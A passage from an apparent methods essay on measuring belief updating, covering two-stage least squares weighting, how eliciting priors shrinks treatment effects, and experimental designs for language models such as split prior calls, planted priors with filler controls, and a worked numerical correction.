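Economists often study how beliefs affect behaviour, such as whether expecting a recession makes people spend less. They typically use *two-stage least squares*, which first estimates how far the information given in the experiment moved people's beliefs and then relates their behaviour to that movement. The result reflects only the people whose beliefs moved.

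Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, worked out how much weight each person gets in the estimate. In the simplest versions, the weight is proportional to how far the information moves the person's belief. Some versions also multiply it by the perception gap, which is the distance between the person's prior and the information. For example, suppose two people start 10 and 30 points from the information and each moves halfway to it. The second person moves three times as far, and so gets three times the weight in a simple version and nine times the weight in a version that includes the gap.

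Other versions use a straight line to predict each person's movement from their prior. If the line predicts a rise for someone whose belief falls, that person counts negatively. Vilfort and Zhang reanalysed one study with methods that avoid this. The estimates for three outcomes shrank to between one-third and two-thirds of their original size, and one outcome was no longer statistically significant.

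Estimates can mislead even when all their weights are positive. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, notes that information often moves beliefs most in people whose behaviour depends least on those beliefs. For instance, people with a lot at stake may already have looked up the facts. The usual estimates then understate how much beliefs affect the average person's behaviour.

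### How asking for a prior affects the posterior

A control group can't remove every effect of asking for a prior. People who have stated an opinion may want to appear consistent, which would make the information seem less effective. They may also guess from the repeated question that the researcher hopes they will change their minds, which would make the information seem more effective. To detect either effect, researchers need some participants who give only a posterior.

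Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies comparing experiments that ask about the outcome before and after the treatment with experiments that ask only afterward. Asking beforehand generally gave the same results, with much greater precision. They encouraged other researchers to do this, and many did.

*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a test with 13,163 Americans. Each person took part in six experiments on political opinions. In two of these, chosen at random, the researchers didn't ask for the person's opinion beforehand. One experiment told some people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In one of the three samples, this raised support for foreign aid by 8.9 points out of 100 among people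 asked only afterwards, and by 6.5 points among those asked both before and after.

Across all the experiments, effects were 20% smaller (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%) when people answered the outcome question before the treatment as well as after it, but standard errors were typically about half as large. Jordan and colleagues therefore still recommend asking beforehand in most studies, and they repeat this advice in a revised version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*.

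Their figures imply that asking for the prior first reduces the expected error in some studies but not others. Let τ be the true effect and s the standard error when the prior is not asked for. Asking adds a bias of 0.2τ but halves the standard error, so the expected squared error is s² without the question and (0.2τ)² + (s/2)² with it. The second is smaller unless τ is more than about 4.3 times s. A small study should therefore ask for the prior, while a very large one may get a more accurate estimate without it.

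#### Why the effects shrink

Jordan and colleagues found some evidence that people try to be consistent. In the three experiments that asked people whether their opinion had changed, the shrinkage was 54% among those who answered correctly and only 2% among the rest. However, people answered this question after the treatment, and the treatment made correct answers less common, so the comparison may be biased. Many people would also have struggled to be consistent on purpose, since half of those whose answers had changed thought that they hadn't.

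Researchers often put the two questions far apart so that people forget their first answer. Separating them didn't help here, and the effects were slightly smaller when more questions came between the two.

These experiments measured support for policies, and factual beliefs may behave differently. Roth and Wohlfart found no significant difference in learning about recessions between people who had given a prior and people who hadn't. If the 20% shrinkage also applied to factual beliefs, an estimated weight of 0.375 would correspond to about 0.47 in people who were never asked for a prior.

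#### Changing the question or the order

Some researchers ask for the prior and the posterior in different formats. Fuster and Zafar cite a study that asked first for the probabilities of different inflation rates and later for a single forecast. Changing the format makes it harder for respondents to repeat their first answer, but respondents differ in which point of their range they report as a single forecast. An individual's change score could therefore reflect the new format instead of a new belief. Comparison with a control group that also switches formats removes the average effect of the switch.

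In another design, each participant sees both conditions, such as favourable and unfavourable evidence, in random order. The first condition may still affect the second answer. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that if this carryover differs between the two orders, the combined estimate is wrong by half the difference. Researchers often test for such a difference and combine the data if they find none. But in one study that Liu and Zhang examined, the smallest difference the test could detect 80% of the time was 0.34 points on a three-point scale, while the smallest treatment effect the study could detect as reliably was 0.20.

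Liu and Zhang think a design in which everyone answers the same first question is easier to defend, because the question's average effect may be the same in every group. Jordan and colleagues' results show that this can't be assumed. In their three experiments with separate treatment and control groups, everyone asked beforehand answered the same first question, yet treatment effects were 21% smaller among them than among people asked only afterwards.

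### Designs for language models

People can give many priors and posteriors in one sitting. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 participants each completed 160 rounds, giving a belief before and after an AI's recommendation. But only a model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, which makes several other designs possible.

#### Splitting the prior calls

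A researcher can ask a model for its prior many times and divide the answers at random into two halves, with averages A and B. The researcher then subtracts B from the posterior to get the update, but uses A as the prior on the horizontal axis:

corrected slope = cov(posterior − B, A) / cov(B, A)

The noise in A doesn't appear in the update, so it can't create a spurious slope. If the doctors described earlier could answer this way, their slope would be zero instead of −0.2. Akke and colleagues' correction for the Martingale Score uses the same logic, but it has to assume that errors at different steps of one piece of reasoning are unrelated. That assumption is much more plausible for errors from separate calls.

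Repetition doesn't remove errors that every call shares. If a particular wording always makes the model answer 10 points too high, both halves will contain that error. The researcher should therefore also use different wordings for A, B and the posterior.

#### Hiding, planting and relabelling answers

A researcher who hides the model's first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, also needs to call the model without giving it evidence, to measure how often its answer changes at random. Leaving the answer visible is better for predicting behavior in ordinary conversation, where the model can see what it said.

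A researcher can test the effect of authorship by attributing the same earlier answer to the model itself, another model or a user, while keeping everything else the same.

With a planted prior, the researcher needs to plant several different values and follow each one with either the evidence or *filler*, a passage of similar length that is unrelated to the question. For a question about a patient's risk, the filler might describe the hospital's visiting hours. The filler condition shows how much the answer changes just because the conversation is longer and the model has to answer again.

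The control-group formula also works for this design. The slope of the answer against the planted prior is the adoption weight, w, with filler and w × (1 − λ) with evidence. Dividing the second slope by the first removes w, just as it removed the reliability before.

### When imposing a prior is the right choice

Imposing a prior is the right choice when the researcher wants to know whether subjects' conclusions follow from the stated premises. In the disease problem described earlier, the correct answer is 41% whatever the subject believes about real diseases, so mixing in their own view is a mistake. The researcher should compare each answer with the one that follows from the premises, instead of looking for a slope between prior and update.

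The premises need to be complete, because people may infer details that are left out. Haaland and colleagues give the example of an imaginary immigrant described as "motivated to find work." People may also infer that this immigrant will fit in culturally, in which case the description changes more than one belief.

An imposed prior is also useful for studying how the starting belief affects updating. Random assignment makes the groups with low and high priors comparable, unlike groups of people who chose their own. The researcher should still ask subjects what prior they have adopted.

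In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed participants a grid of 100 black and white squares, of which 0, 20, 40, 50, 70 or 90 were white. A computer picked one square at random. Participants estimated the chance that it was white, saw a test result that was 60% or 80% accurate, and estimated again. The researchers could therefore measure how well people had taken in the prior separately from how they updated from it.

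Participants gave the prior more weight and the test less when they had up to 30 seconds to study the grid than when it appeared for a quarter of a second. But everyone did the quick version first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Removes or reveals | Leaves | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group without information | Slopes from noise and partial adoption | Effects of asking for a prior; anchoring on the information | Part of the sample gets no information |
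| Two different pieces of information | Noise in the prior; effects of receiving any information | Anchoring | Needs two honest sources that disagree |
| Group never asked for a prior | Consistency and guessing the researcher's aim | Individual updates remain unknown | Less precise, so needs more people |
| New question format for the posterior | Some pressure to be consistent | Differences in how people translate between formats | Individual change scores lose their meaning |
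| Follow-up weeks later | Short-lived anchoring | Forgetting; outside news | Some people don't return |
| Separate calls with the first answer hidden | Attachment to a visible answer | Random changes | Less like a real conversation |
| Many calls, split into halves | Noise that differs between calls | Errors that all calls share | Many more calls |
| Several planted priors, each with evidence or filler | Partial adoption; effects of being asked again | Doubt about whether the model treats the prior as its own | Calls multiply with each added value |
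| Same text with different authors | Effect of apparent authorship | Authors may seem unequally reliable | An extra set of calls for each author |

Asking for a prior can also make participants drop out. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes a constant sample size. Halving the standard error is equivalent to quadrupling the sample, so a study would have to lose three-quarters of its participants to cancel that gain. Much smaller losses could still bias the results if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

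None of these designs removes the limits at the ends of the scale, so the researcher still has to choose questions that leave beliefs room to move in both directions, or analyse the answers in log-odds.

### A worked correction

Suppose a researcher asks a model what percentage of households in a city own a car. The researcher plants an earlier estimate of 20%, 50% or 80%, then adds either a survey that found 70% or filler of the same length. The model answers 200 times in each of the six conditions, with these averages:

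| Planted prior | Answer after filler | Answer after survey | Naive update | Effect of survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 38.5% | +18.5 | +10.5 |
| 50% | 46% | 52% | +2 | +6 |
| 80% | 64% | 65.5% | −14.5 | +1.5 |

The naive update is the answer after the survey minus the planted prior. It falls by 33 points as the prior rises by 60, a slope of −0.55, so a researcher without the filler condition might conclude that the model gave the survey a weight of 0.55. No weight between 0 and 1 could produce the last row, though, where the answer went from 80% to 65.5%, past the survey's 70%.

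This happened because the model had mixed each planted prior with a belief of its own. Its answers after filler rise by 36 points over the same range, so w is 0.6. When the planted prior was 80%, the model answered 64% after filler and 65.5% after the survey. The survey therefore raised the answer by 1.5 points, although the naive update, measured from the planted 80%, was a fall of 14.5 points.

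After the survey, the answers rise by 27 points, a slope of 0.45. The corrected weight is:

λ = 1 − 0.45/0.6 = 0.25

Each row gives the same result. In the first row, the survey moved the answer by 10.5 of the 42 points between 28% and 70%, a quarter of the distance. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for λ would run from about 0.15 to 0.35, well below the naive estimate of 0.55.

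The researcher can then repeat the experiment with no earlier estimate in the conversation, to check whether planting a prior changed how the model used the survey. After filler alone, the model should answer 40%, the belief that it mixed with the planted priors. If the survey raises this to 47.5%, the weight is again 0.25, and the planted priors did not affect how the model used the evidence. If the survey raises it to 55%, the weight is 0.5, so the model responds twice as strongly to evidence without an earlier estimate in the conversation, and the experiment with planted priors understated how much it normally updates.
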